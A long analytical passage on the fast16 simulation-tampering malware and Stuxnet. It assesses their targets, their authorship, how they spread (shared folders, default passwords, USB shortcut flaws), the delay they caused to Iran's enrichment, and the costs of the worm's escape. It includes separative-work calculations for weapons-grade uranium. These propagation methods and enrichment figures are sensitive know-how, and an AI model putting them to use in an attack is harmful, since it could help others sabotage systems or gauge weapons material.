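| AUTODYN | 10% at 47 g/cm³ | 95% | 84% | 30.9 g/cm³ |
| AUTODYN | 10% at 40 g/cm³ | 91% | 73% | 30.6 g/cm³ |

David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not find a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. In most versions the error stayed that small only for the first gram or so beyond the threshold. Because it grew gradually, the resulting curve looked physically plausible. But a design that compressed the core much further would have produced errors far above 5%. Symantec also found a cruder mechanism that abruptly cut certain outputs to 10% of their normal value.

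It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. In Zetter's account, they would have seen too little pressure in the core and decided that the design had failed. They might then have added explosives or reworked their mathematics to fix a problem that did not exist. But when Symantec ran a tampered simulation up to 33 g/cm³, the material compressed more than it really would have, presumably because the reduced pressure resisted compression less. An engineer looking at density alone might have thought the design better than it was. Symantec leaves open whether users saw a false failure, a false success or just odd numbers.

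### Why a second computer gave the same answer

Engineers can check a suspicious result by rerunning the calculation on another computer, so fast16 included a separate program to spread the driver. This program looked for other Windows computers on the network, copied itself to them through shared folders and started itself there. According to SentinelOne, it relied on weak or default administrator passwords and would not spread from a computer running any of 18 security products. Once the driver was on the neighboring computers, rerunning the calculation on them would give the same false result.

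The carrier copied itself only to addresses on the local network, so it stayed inside the organization it had entered. Symantec and SentinelOne describe this spread in detail but don't explain how the first copy got in.

The attackers also had to adapt the malware to different versions of the software. Its patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, and the attackers seem to have added at least one older build after a newer one. Vikram Thakur, Symantec's technical director, told Zero Day that the attackers may have received continuing intelligence about which version the engineers were using.

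### Whether the engineers noticed

The order of those builds is also the best hint that the victims noticed a problem. Engineers who got strange results may have blamed a new release and gone back to an old one, and the attackers may then have targeted the old one too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and it depends on the assumption that the attackers added the groups in sequence.

Engineers would also have had a technical reason for suspicion. Fast16 changed single outputs but left related ones alone, so its results would not always have been consistent. Symantec thinks a layman would have accepted the graphs but an expert might have noticed the inconsistencies. Even then, the expert would not have known the cause. Thakur points out that people mostly trusted computers in 2005, and engineers with bad results would have suspected their own model or the commercial software long before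 sabotage.

Nobody has identified a victim of fast16, but its entry in the NSA's list suggests that somebody used it, since operators would have little reason to look out for an unused driver.

### Was Iran the target?

Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain Iran was the target, though Albright says in the same article that he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He says the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran. The focus on uranium is a fairly strong clue because North Korea's weapons program then relied mainly on plutonium. Albright adds that, according to academic publications, people in Iran were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time.

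This view is harder to support if Iran halted its weapons work in late 2003, as American intelligence later judged, because there may then have been few such simulations to sabotage by the summer of 2005. Albright answers that the work continued on a much smaller scale, with computer models in place of physical tests. Intelligence agencies also believed the program was active while the attackers were writing fast16, and that belief would have been reason enough to write it.

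Later Iranian research is weaker evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found that many recent Iranian studies had probably violated the 2015 nuclear deal's ban on using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. This shows a lasting interest in the subject, but not who was running LS-DYNA in 2005.

### Who wrote it, and when

The case for an American or allied author rests mostly on the leaked NSA list. The agency's instruction to operators to carry on when they found fast16 implies that it knew whose malware it was and did not mind. SentinelOne also found marks in the code from version-control tools of the 1970s and 1980s, which were rare in Windows software by the time fast16 was written. The firm takes them as a sign of veteran engineers who had worked on the older, high-security systems common in government. None of this evidence shows whether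 the NSA or a close partner such as Israel wrote fast16, and no official has spoken about it the way anonymous officials spoke about Stuxnet.

The dates are more certain. Timestamps date the driver to 19 July 2005 and the carrier to 30 August 2005, and the driver cannot run on Windows 7 or later. Attackers can forge timestamps, but these are consistent with the software of the period.

SentinelOne announced that fast16 preceded Stuxnet by at least five years, counting from 2005, when fast16 was compiled, to 2010, when the public learned of Stuxnet. But Stuxnet's first known use in Iran was in 2007, only about two years after fast16 was compiled. Even that gap overstates the difference, because preparations for Stuxnet were already under way in 2005. Zetter concludes that the two ran side by side, as parts of one campaign against different stages of bomb-making. This explanation fits the dates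 better, provided that Iran was the target of both.

### A Chinese firm's view of the disclosure

The Chinese security company Antiy published a long reply to SentinelOne within days, titled *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. The reply praises the technical work and also rejects the five-year gap, but it treats SentinelOne's publication as an American operation to intimidate Iran. It cites the timing in April 2026, when negotiations had nearly collapsed and a renewed war looked possible, as well as SentinelOne's growing income from US government contracts and the researchers' talk of a "nightmare".

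This evidence is circumstantial, and the date has a simpler explanation. The researchers had worked on the sample on and off since 2019 and presented it once they understood it. Their report also linked the malware to the NSA leak, which drew attention to a probable American or allied attack. Antiy has its own stake, since a SentinelOne researcher had publicly criticized its label for elite American hacking groups, and Antiy offers fast16 as proof that the label is sound. Still, the disclosure may well have the effect Antiy describes, whatever the motive. Zetter, who has no quarrel with SentinelOne, also calls the disclosure a reminder to Iran that nothing in its nuclear program is safe from digital sabotage.

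Antiy relied on the April list of programs, so its account of the sabotage described a strategy against buildings, dams and water systems as well as nuclear work. The later analysis removed the basis for that broader claim. Antiy also wrote that fast16 altered results only around the fifth or sixth significant digit, but Symantec's figures show errors of several percent almost immediately.

### False results and broken machines

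Early commentators expected fast16 to cause physical failures. SentinelOne raised the possibility of catastrophic damage, and Reversemode imagined parts breaking sooner than their designers had calculated. Albright strongly doubts that false calculations ever got into a working device. He thinks the engineers would have kept getting bad results they couldn't fix and perhaps quarreled over whose fault it was, and that the program would have lost time, money and morale.

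The owner of a broken centrifuge knows that it is broken, even without knowing why, and can install a spare. A false simulation can make engineers abandon a design that worked and lose months on another. They may also assume the failure was their own. Documents that Israel obtained in 2018 show that Iran's weapons program already had design problems and gaps in its scientific knowledge before 2003, so further disappointing results would not have seemed strange.

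To detect the false results, the victims would have to check them against a source the attacker had not touched. They could use a physical experiment, but if Albright is right, Iran had stopped doing those and depended on the simulations. They could also rerun the calculations on a separate computer that had never shared a network with the others. According to Red Sky Alliance, Nick Fountain of NPR's *Planet Money* described fast16 as epistemic warfare because it attacked the victims' confidence that they could know anything from their own work.

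The same features make fast16's effect hard to measure. Symantec judges that fast16 would likely have delayed the construction of a weapon but does not estimate by how long. The malware left no wreckage for inspectors to count, and any engineers it deceived may have learned of it only in 2026, if at all.

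## How much did Stuxnet slow Iran's enrichment?

Unlike fast16, Stuxnet broke centrifuges in a plant that IAEA inspectors visited and filmed, and their quarterly reports give a fairly good record of what happened there. Iran lost about 1,000 machines around the end of 2009 and had fewer enriching for more than a year. Over the same period, its stock of enriched uranium grew at an increasing rate. Analysts disagree about how much faster it would have grown without the worm.

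### What the inspectors counted

The table covers the main plant at Natanz from late 2008 to late 2011. The weights are for uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to about 3.5%, and roughly two-thirds of that weight is uranium. The last column gives the average monthly increase since the row above.

| Date | Centrifuges enriching | Centrifuges installed, in all | Enriched gas produced since 2007 (kg) | Output per month (kg) |
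|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2008 | 3,772 | 5,904 | 839 | – |
| Jan 2009 | 3,936 | 5,904 | 1,010 | 69 |
| May 2009 | 4,920 | 7,052 | 1,339 | 83 |
| Oct 2009 | 3,936 | 8,692 | 1,763 | 85 |
| Jan 2010 | 3,772 | 8,610 | 2,065 | 101 |
| Oct 2010 | 4,816 | – | 3,183 | 124 |
| Oct 2011 | 5,860 | about 8,000 | 4,871 | 147 |

All of these figures come from IAEA inspectors, some through other groups' summaries. The first two machine counts are from *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, a running tally by the Wisconsin Project, an American arms-control group. The May 2009 row is from Albright and Shire (2009), *IAEA Report on Iran*. The October 2009 figures and the uranium totals for the previous winter are from the IAEA's reports of February and November 2009. The January 2010 row is from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), and the October 2010 row is from Albright, Stricker and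 Walrond (2010), *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*. The last row combines machine counts from Albright and Walrond (2011), *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, with a uranium total from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2012).

Between May 2009 and January 2010, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by almost a quarter, yet monthly output rose by about a fifth. The rise was probably steeper than the table shows. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* gives an increase from 86 to 117 kg a month, with one cascade fewer in operation.

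The centrifuges that kept running did more work on average. The effort needed to enrich uranium is measured in separative work units (SWU). Albright and Walrond calculated that the average IR-1 centrifuge at Natanz produced 0.5 to 0.64 SWU a year in the second half of 2009 and about 0.9 that winter. They suggest that the machines still enriching were mostly in the oldest part of the plant, which had always worked better, so the average rose when the poor performers stopped. It fell to 0.74 by August 2011, after Iran had returned the newer cascades to service. By then the plant needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce what about 4,820 would have produced a year earlier.

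### The thousand machines

In December 2010 Albright and colleagues reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Nearly all the visible trouble was in module A26, the second block of 18 cascades that Iran built. Twelve of its cascades were enriching in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the end of January 2010, technicians had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 12 cascades that were not enriching in November.

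*Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that over about six months, UN officials watched through the inspectors' cameras as workers carried out crate after crate of broken equipment and brought in hundreds of new machines.

The timing fits Stuxnet. The version that changed the centrifuges' speed dates from June 2009, and the Institute estimates that it could have taken months to cross the air gap. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", though he insisted it had done no harm. That same month, President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

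But IR-1 centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA told the Institute that up to 10% could fail in a normal year. At that rate, a plant of 8,700 machines would lose more than 400 in six months, and no one could tell from the camera footage whether a machine had been sabotaged or had failed on its own. Module A26 had also begun to lose cascades by August 2009, which is early for the effects of a worm released in late June.

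Albright and his co-authors thought it possible that the centrifuges in A26 failed simply because they were badly made, but that would not explain why they ran for so long before failing together. Langner has no doubt about the code's purpose but is more cautious about its effect. The Langner Group points out that nobody knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

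The true number could also be higher. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the valve attack was apparently active by late 2007 and could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. Those losses would have looked like ordinary breakage, and the figure of 1,000 excludes them. At the end of 2010, The Langner Group expected that far more than 1,000 machines had already been damaged and that the next inspection would settle the question. In February 2011, the Institute still put the losses at about 1,000.

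Stuxnet probably caused most of the unusual breakage in A26, but the 1,000 centrifuges Iran replaced include some that would have failed anyway.

### What 984 centrifuges were worth

Six full cascades hold 984 centrifuges, and many later accounts give that as the toll. At about 0.8 SWU a year each, a round figure within Albright and Walrond's range for 2010 and 2011, the lost capacity was:

984 × 0.8 = about 790 SWU a year

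To compare this with a bomb, one needs the work required to make weapons-grade uranium. The standard formula is:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the weights of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. To make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a plant takes in about 218 kg and discards 217. The formula then gives 193 SWU. The IAEA's planning figure for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of 90% material, which takes about 5,400 SWU.

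Other analysts assume a bomb needs less uranium. *Iran Now on the Brink of Acquiring the Bomb*, from the American nonproliferation group NPEC, uses 20 kg of highly enriched uranium, which takes about 3,900 SWU to produce. The Wisconsin Project uses 16 kg plus some loss in manufacture, which takes about 3,400 SWU. If a weapon takes 5,000 SWU, losing 984 machines for a full year deprived Iran of about 16% of the enrichment work needed for one. If it takes 3,400 SWU, the share is 23%. The lost work equals a little under three months of the whole plant's output at the rate of early 2010.

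That comparison starts from natural uranium, but Iran already had a stock enriched to 3.5%. The Wisconsin Project calculates that turning a bomb's worth of that stock into weapons-grade uranium takes only about 840 SWU. If Iran had rushed to build a weapon, the missing centrifuges could have done nearly all of that work in a year. But thousands of others were still running and could have done it in about three months.

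The figure of 790 SWU may be too high for three reasons. Iran replaced the machines within months, and if that took half a year, the loss was nearer 400 SWU. Most of the machines came from cascades that were no longer enriching by November 2009, so removing them barely reduced production at the time. They had also probably performed below average. At 0.55 SWU per machine, which was typical of the plant that autumn, a year without them would have meant a loss of about 540 SWU.

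Estimates of output per machine differ too. The Wisconsin Project put it at 0.3 SWU in mid-2009, down from 0.5 the year before. In July 2010 Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists told the Financial Times that Iran's centrifuges were working at 20% efficiency. Albright, Brannan and Stricker replied in *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?* (2010) that the latest data showed two to three times that efficiency.

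The sum also omits some losses. Iran shut down many cascades for months as a precaution. For about a year, it had roughly 1,000 fewer machines enriching than in May 2009, counting idle machines whether or not the worm had affected them. At 0.9 SWU each, that comes to about 900 SWU, but this overlaps with the first figure and cannot be added to it. Albright and Walrond also thought the speed changes might have shortened the lives of the centrifuges that survived.

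The Institute believed that Iran would struggle to replace the centrifuges it lost. Its February 2011 update, quoted in Iran Times, estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total and had already used about 11,000, including those that Stuxnet and routine failures had destroyed. The shortage was of a special steel for the rotors, which sanctions made hard to buy. On that estimate, the worm had destroyed 7 or 8% of all the IR-1s Iran would ever be able to build. But by the end of 2013 Iran had more than 18,000 installed, so the estimate was much too low.

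### How long a delay?

Early estimates of the delay were high. The security firm Kaspersky Lab said Stuxnet might have set back Iran's progress toward a weapon by five years or more. Sanger's 2012 article reported a lower estimate from inside the Obama administration, 18 months to two years, and said some experts in and out of government doubted it. The officials never published their reasoning. Unlike outside analysts, they could read intercepted Iranian messages, but they were also judging their own operation.

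Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, argued the opposite in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), calling the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. Barzashka relied on the IAEA's physical inventories, in which the uranium is weighed and measured. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes the conclusion that there was "no setback during that period", because the plant's performance improved every year. Barzashka concedes that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate".

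Barzashka also argued that Stuxnet may have been a net benefit to Iran. In this view, the worm made the Iranians protect their plants more carefully, so later cyberattacks would be harder. It also led the rest of the world to believe that the program had suffered a major setback, so Iran could carry on quietly. The first argument is plausible, but the second is weaker because the United States and Europe imposed their heaviest sanctions on Iran in the two years after the worm's discovery. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* reports that intelligence agencies rejected the analysis and said Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production.

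The political scientist Jon Lindsay takes a middle position. He writes, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with the scholar Kello, he argues that the effect was limited because the attack could work only while hidden, so it had to avoid doing enough damage to reveal itself. Once Iran knew about the worm, it could also use the free repairs that security companies around the world had published after analyzing the code.

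Langner agrees that Stuxnet did not significantly reduce Iran's output of enriched uranium, and calls this undisputable. He thinks that was never the aim of the worm, which he calls a "low-yield weapon" built to wear the plant down slowly. He still estimates that it set Iran back two years. He notes that Pakistan went from nothing to producing low-enriched uranium in about two years, while Iran took more than ten. But most of that time had passed before any version of the worm existed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much delay the worm caused.

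Sudden destruction might have set Iran back more than Langner allows. He argues that it would have been no more effective than gradual damage because Iran had enough spare centrifuges. But his numbers for the spares closely match the IAEA's counts of centrifuges that Iran had installed but was not feeding with gas. If those are the same machines, many of the spares were already connected in the cascade halls. Some were spinning empty, and an attack on the controllers could have reached them too.

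Everyone in this debate works from the same counts. What nobody has is a record of how the plant would have grown without sabotage. The answer changes a great deal depending on which trend one extends:

- Iran added 984 enriching centrifuges between January and May 2009. At that pace it would have had 5,860 by the autumn of 2009. It actually reached that number in the spring of 2011, about a year and a half later.
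- From May 2008 to January 2009 it added only about 75 a month. At that pace it would have reached 5,860 in mid-2010, and the delay shrinks to ten months or so.
- If the machines in A26 were bad from the start, the expansion would have stalled anyway, and the worm's share of the delay could be close to nothing.

The first of these comes close to the officials' figure and may be how they arrived at it. But it counts machines, and no delay is visible in the amount of uranium Iran enriched. By the Wisconsin Project's estimates, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb, if enriched further, by December 2008, for a second by the end of 2009, a third by August 2010, a fourth by April 2011 and a fifth by November 2011. The intervals got shorter during the attack and after it.

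The Cato Institute goes further and suggests that the attack spurred Iran to produce more. It says the number of operating centrifuges rose during the attack, but by the IAEA's counts the number fell from May 2009 to January 2010. Output rose because the average machine performed better, which the loss of bad machines would explain without any change in Iran's resolve.

The Institute for Science and International Security reported in February 2011 that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. PressTV, Iran's English-language state broadcaster, quoted only the part about enriched uranium. The full statement fits the data better than any of the single figures for the delay. Iran probably lost a few months' worth of enrichment work to Stuxnet, which may also have held up the plant's growth for about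 a year.

The attackers seem to have wanted to do more damage. The same update, excerpted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, reports that in the spring of 2010 they reinfected two of their original Iranian targets and infected a new one. The Institute could not tell whether disappointment or success had encouraged them, but it concluded that centrifuges may be harder to destroy by cyberattack than people often believe.

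### What the engineers could no longer trust

Unexplained centrifuge failures slow enrichment by more than the loss of the broken machines, because engineers have to investigate and may stop working machines while they do. According to Sanger's officials, the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw. They also shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges to search for sabotage, and dismissed staff. This happened during the early attacks, before anyone in Iran knew there was a worm.

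The Institute's 2011 update said that once the Iranians knew the cause, the code must have unsettled them, because it contained details of Natanz that only an insider could have supplied. Iran also bought much of its equipment through smugglers, and it now had reason to suspect every foreign part. The alternative was to copy industrial goods at home, which Iran did slowly and badly. In mid-November 2010, Iran briefly halted all enrichment at Natanz and gave no explanation. Albright and colleagues wondered whether the worm had caused more damage or whether Iran was removing it from the plant, which would have meant lost production even though no centrifuges were destroyed.

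Most of the evidence for this distrust is inference from outside or comes from officials who wanted the operation to look clever. Some of the predictions were also wrong. One Western intelligence official expected Iran to hesitate before building another secret enrichment plant, because foreigners evidently knew so much. Iran later built one at Isfahan that inspectors have still not seen. The distrust was probably real and damaging for a year or two, but it did not stop Iran from expanding enrichment.

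### What later setbacks did to enrichment

By 2013 Iran had 8,271 kg of low-enriched uranium, almost ten times as much as in 2008. That November it agreed to an interim freeze. The IAEA (2014) found that Iran had since installed no more centrifuges and was diluting or converting its stock of higher-enriched uranium, though it continued enriching uranium up to 5% at about the same rate.

The full nuclear agreement of 2015 did far more. It limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges at Natanz, all IR-1s, and capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and its stock fell more than 95% from the 2013 level. During the Stuxnet campaign, the stock had grown every quarter. The limits held for more than three years, until Iran began to exceed them in 2019, the year after the United States withdrew from the deal.

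American officials had hoped that sabotage would delay Iran's program long enough to reach an agreement like the 2015 nuclear deal. The Cato Institute doubts that the sabotage helped. It points out that Iran had offered intrusive inspections in 2003, when it had 164 centrifuges running, and had agreed in 2010 to send uranium abroad, months before anyone identified Stuxnet. Both episodes make it hard to credit the worm with a deal that came five years after its discovery, though they don't prove that Iran would have accepted the 2015 terms earlier.

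Sabotage resumed in the summer of 2020, when an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. In April 2021, days after talks on reviving the 2015 agreement opened in Vienna, an attack cut the plant's power. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that Iran acknowledged damage to centrifuges and that David Albright thought they were the intended target.

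Within a week Iran had begun enriching to 60%, a level it had never attempted before. By September 2022 it was making 3.9 kg of 60% uranium a month with only two cascades of advanced centrifuges, according to the *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022). Output of 20% uranium at Fordow, its fortified underground plant, had risen from 19.9 to 29 kg a month. Iran might have taken these steps anyway as the talks dragged on, so the sabotage may not have caused them. As with Stuxnet, Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew despite the damage to its centrifuges, but this time the uranium was much closer to weapons grade.

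Bombing reduced Iran's enrichment capacity far more than any earlier setback. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all its enrichment plants except possibly the one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But the attacks also drove the inspectors out, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. Iran was bombed again in 2026, but there are no counts to measure the effect on enrichment.

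### What Iran has now

The IAEA's last estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. It also could not confirm that Iran had stopped enriching.

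Such a stock needs very little further enrichment to become weapons material. If all of it is at 60% and the waste contains 10% uranium-235, the formula above gives about 75 SWU per weapon. The stock would be enough for about ten weapons, so enriching all of it would take roughly 740 SWU. The 984 IR-1s that Iran lost around 2009 could have done that in a year, and Iran's newer centrifuges are considerably more productive.

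Iran may still have a place to enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA planned to inspect the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. In March 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that a significant part of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

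## How did Stuxnet get out of Natanz, and what did that cost?

Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reports that Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by 29 September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. Symantec had monitored traffic from infected computers to the attackers' servers since 20 July, so its count left out computers without an internet connection. It saw no new infections from Iran from 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the traffic. Kaspersky Lab's *Stuxnet* (2014) puts the total in the hundreds of thousands. Very few of these computers can have been involved in uranium enrichment.

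### How each version spread

The 2007 version spread only in Siemens project files, so it needed a courier, and by 2009 the attackers had probably lost theirs. Later versions had to spread on their own to the laptops that engineers used to program the controllers. Those laptops were seldom on any network, so Symantec thinks the worm was meant to spread through a company's local network first and then reach them on a USB stick.

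McDonald and colleagues list one way of spreading in the 2007 version and six in the June 2009 version. The new ones included shared folders, a flaw in the Windows print service and a password that Siemens had built into its database software. On USB sticks, the 2009 version added a second "Open" command to the drive's menu, which ran the worm before showing the files. The March 2010 version replaced this trick with a zero-day in the way Windows handles shortcut icons, so viewing the folder was enough to run the worm. The April 2010 version was almost identical to the March one.

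### Ten first infections

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the machine's name, network and the time to a log inside its own file, so every copy carried a history of its infections back to the first computer. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organizations with a presence in Iran. Symantec did not name the organizations, but Kaspersky Lab later identified them from the network names.

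| Organization | First infected | Infected again |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic, industrial automation | 23 June 2009 | 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh, industrial automation | 28 June 2009 | 23 March and 13 May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group, under US sanctions | 7 July 2009 | – |
| Control-Gostar Jahed, industrial automation | 19 July 2009 | – |
| Probably Kala Electric, centrifuge development | 11 May 2010, on three computers | – |

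The dates come from Symantec and depend on the clocks of the infected computers. Kaspersky Lab dates the Control-Gostar Jahed infection to 7 July. The first infection, at Foolad Technic, came only 12 hours after the attackers compiled the worm, which Kaspersky Lab thinks almost rules out a USB stick. If so, the attackers had some faster way in.

The March 2010 version caused 69% of the traced infections. All of these infections, more than 8,000, started from one computer at Behpajooh. It was probably a laptop, since its network address changed within days. On 24 April the worm spread from Behpajooh to what was most likely Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had connections to dozens of other companies. By July this chain of infections had reached firms in Russia and Belarus.

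Yet the worm hardly spread from Behpajooh after the other two infections there, and the one in May used nearly the same code as the one in March. The link to the steelworks probably mattered more than any change to the worm. Symantec cautions that it recovered only a small share of all copies and very few from 2009.

### Two accounts of the escape

Officials who spoke to Sanger said the worm escaped from the plant. They said a new version had just gone into Natanz in the summer of 2010 when an error in the code let it spread to an engineer's computer that was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later went online, the worm failed to detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world. One of the officials briefing Obama said, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis". Vice President Joe Biden also blamed the Israelis and said they had gone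 too far, according to ProPublica's summary of Sanger's story.

In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first thought intelligence officials had released the worm outside the plant, hoping it would get in.

The forensic evidence suggests that Stuxnet spread mostly from companies the attackers infected on the way to Natanz, rather than from the plant itself. Liam O Murchu of Symantec, quoted in *Iranian contractor named as Stuxnet* (2014), said that every copy the firm had seen originated outside Natanz. The infected companies also had other customers. Ralph Langner describes how contractors would have taken infected laptops to, say, a cement plant, where other contractors would have picked up the worm and taken it further. Some of these companies also connected to distant offices through private links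 over the internet, so a worm that could spread only on local networks could still reach other continents.

There are technical objections to Sanger's version too. The Langner Group points out that an infected controller held only the payload, with none of the code that infects Windows computers, so the worm could not have jumped from a controller to a laptop. Schneier (2012), in *Another Stuxnet Post*, reprinted the same objection from Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens' programming tools. Constantine added that the worm had no means of spreading across the open internet, and that its last revision came months before the supposed escape. (Constantine dated that revision to March. The last known version is from April, which is still too early for Sanger's timing.)

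An engineer's laptop could still have caught the worm at Natanz, from a USB stick or another Windows computer, and carried it out. The logs show only where each chain of infections began, so one that started at a contractor could have passed through the plant on its way out. But the worm did not need to escape from Natanz to spread as it did, and Behpajooh and the steelworks offer a simpler explanation for the largest known branch.

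The officials may have been passing on a garbled version of real events. A laptop was involved, though apparently at Behpajooh, and Stuxnet's developers did change the code in March 2010, but they did so deliberately to make it spread better. The people briefing Obama were also unsure what had happened, since the official who blamed Israel told him that "we don't know if we were part of that activity".

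Later versions of the worm sent each infected computer's name and address to the attackers' servers, along with whether it had the Siemens software. Officials also told Sanger that the worm was never supposed to leave the Natanz machines, but that is hard to believe of these versions. Langner concludes that the attackers expected the worm to spread to bystanders, accepted this and watched it closely. The attackers could have learned from these reports which contractors worked at Natanz, who else they worked for, and perhaps where Iran had undeclared nuclear sites.

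### How researchers found it and worked out its purpose

A technical support call led to the discovery of Stuxnet. Sergey Ulasen was working at VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Minsk, when a customer in Iran reported an unusual fault (interview in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*, Kaspersky, 2011). The customer's computer kept restarting (Zetter, 2011). On 17 June 2010, VirusBlokAda reported the worm and the shortcut flaw it used.

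Falliere and colleagues later explained that when Symantec's analysts began work in mid-July, they concentrated first on the zero-day flaw and then took the worm for a spying tool. This was a reasonable guess, since Stuxnet did collect information about Siemens projects. On 6 August Symantec reported that Stuxnet could also put hidden code on industrial controllers, which meant it could interfere with machinery.

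Antivirus companies could detect Stuxnet within weeks, but researchers needed about six months, until around the end of 2010, and some knowledge of centrifuges to work out which machinery it targeted. They identified the machinery from the frequency converters and from the number 164, which Langner recognized as the number of centrifuges in a Natanz cascade.

### What the exposure cost

The attackers lost their secrecy and most of their chance of using the same method again. Obama ordered the attacks to continue, and Sanger reports that another version brought down nearly 1,000 centrifuges within a week. This conflicts with the inspectors' counts, which place that loss around the end of 2009. If Sanger's sources misdated the loss, the 2010 versions exposed the operation without destroying many centrifuges.

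Stuxnet used four unpatched Windows flaws. Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw on 2 August 2010, the print flaw on 14 September and a third on 12 October. But others had already known about at least two of the flaws. Other malware had used the shortcut flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine had published the print flaw in April 2009, though nobody at Microsoft or Symantec made the connection until later. The attackers also lost the use of two stolen certificates, which the issuer revoked in July. They lost their two control servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, after someone redirected the servers' web addresses.

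The later versions of Stuxnet also exposed the 2007 version, because they still contained its valve attack in disabled form. Langner doubts that anyone would have found the 2007 version otherwise, and he says the leftover code provided the best evidence of what the target was. The disclosure also gave other states and criminals working code to study.

The harm to bystanders is harder to estimate. If 40% of 100,000 infected computers were outside Iran, and each of those 40,000 took two hours to clean, the cleanup would have taken one person about 40 years of work. That is a small burden worldwide, though the real effort could have been several times greater if companies also checked their controllers. Farwell and Rohozinski (2011), in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*, report that Siemens acknowledged infections at 14 industrial plants in and outside Iran. Iran also confirmed that personal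 computers at its Bushehr power plant were infected but denied that the infections had caused much damage. No physical damage to plants abroad has come to light.

### What limited the harm, and what the limits missed

The payload's target check was the main protection for everyone else. A power station or steelworks could have the worm on every computer and its controllers would still work normally.

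The attackers also put limits on how the worm spread:

- It looked for new victims only on local networks and removable drives, and never tried random internet addresses.
- It copied itself to USB sticks only during the first 21 days after infecting a computer.
- It deleted itself from a stick once that stick had infected three computers.
- It would not install itself or infect a drive after 24 June 2012.

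The limit of three computers per stick sounds strict, but it allows very fast growth. If every infected computer passed the worm to one stick, and every stick infected three more computers, ten rounds would produce:

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 infected computers

Real spread was less regular, but one computer could also infect several USB sticks, and the limit did not apply to spread over networks. The limit slowed each step but did not cap the total number of infections.

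The expiry date came two years after the discovery, so it did not prevent the spread in 2010. It also left existing copies in place. The 2007 version had stopped spreading in July 2009, yet McDonald and colleagues reported in 2013 that Symantec had found dormant copies around the world the year before. There were few of them, but anyone who found one could reverse-engineer it.

The attackers also could not recall the worm. It could remove itself from Windows computers, but Langner found nothing that could switch off the code already on a controller. Only Iranian engineers could have done that, by reloading every controller from a clean computer. He concludes that when Obama's advisers discussed stopping the campaign, they could at most have stopped sending new versions. In August 2010 Iran cut the connection to the control servers, and the attackers could no longer monitor or update the copies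 there.

### Reach and secrecy

The 2007 version went unrecognized for more than five years, and the June 2009 version remained undiscovered for nearly a year. The most contagious version became public 86 days after it first infected Behpajooh on 23 March 2010.

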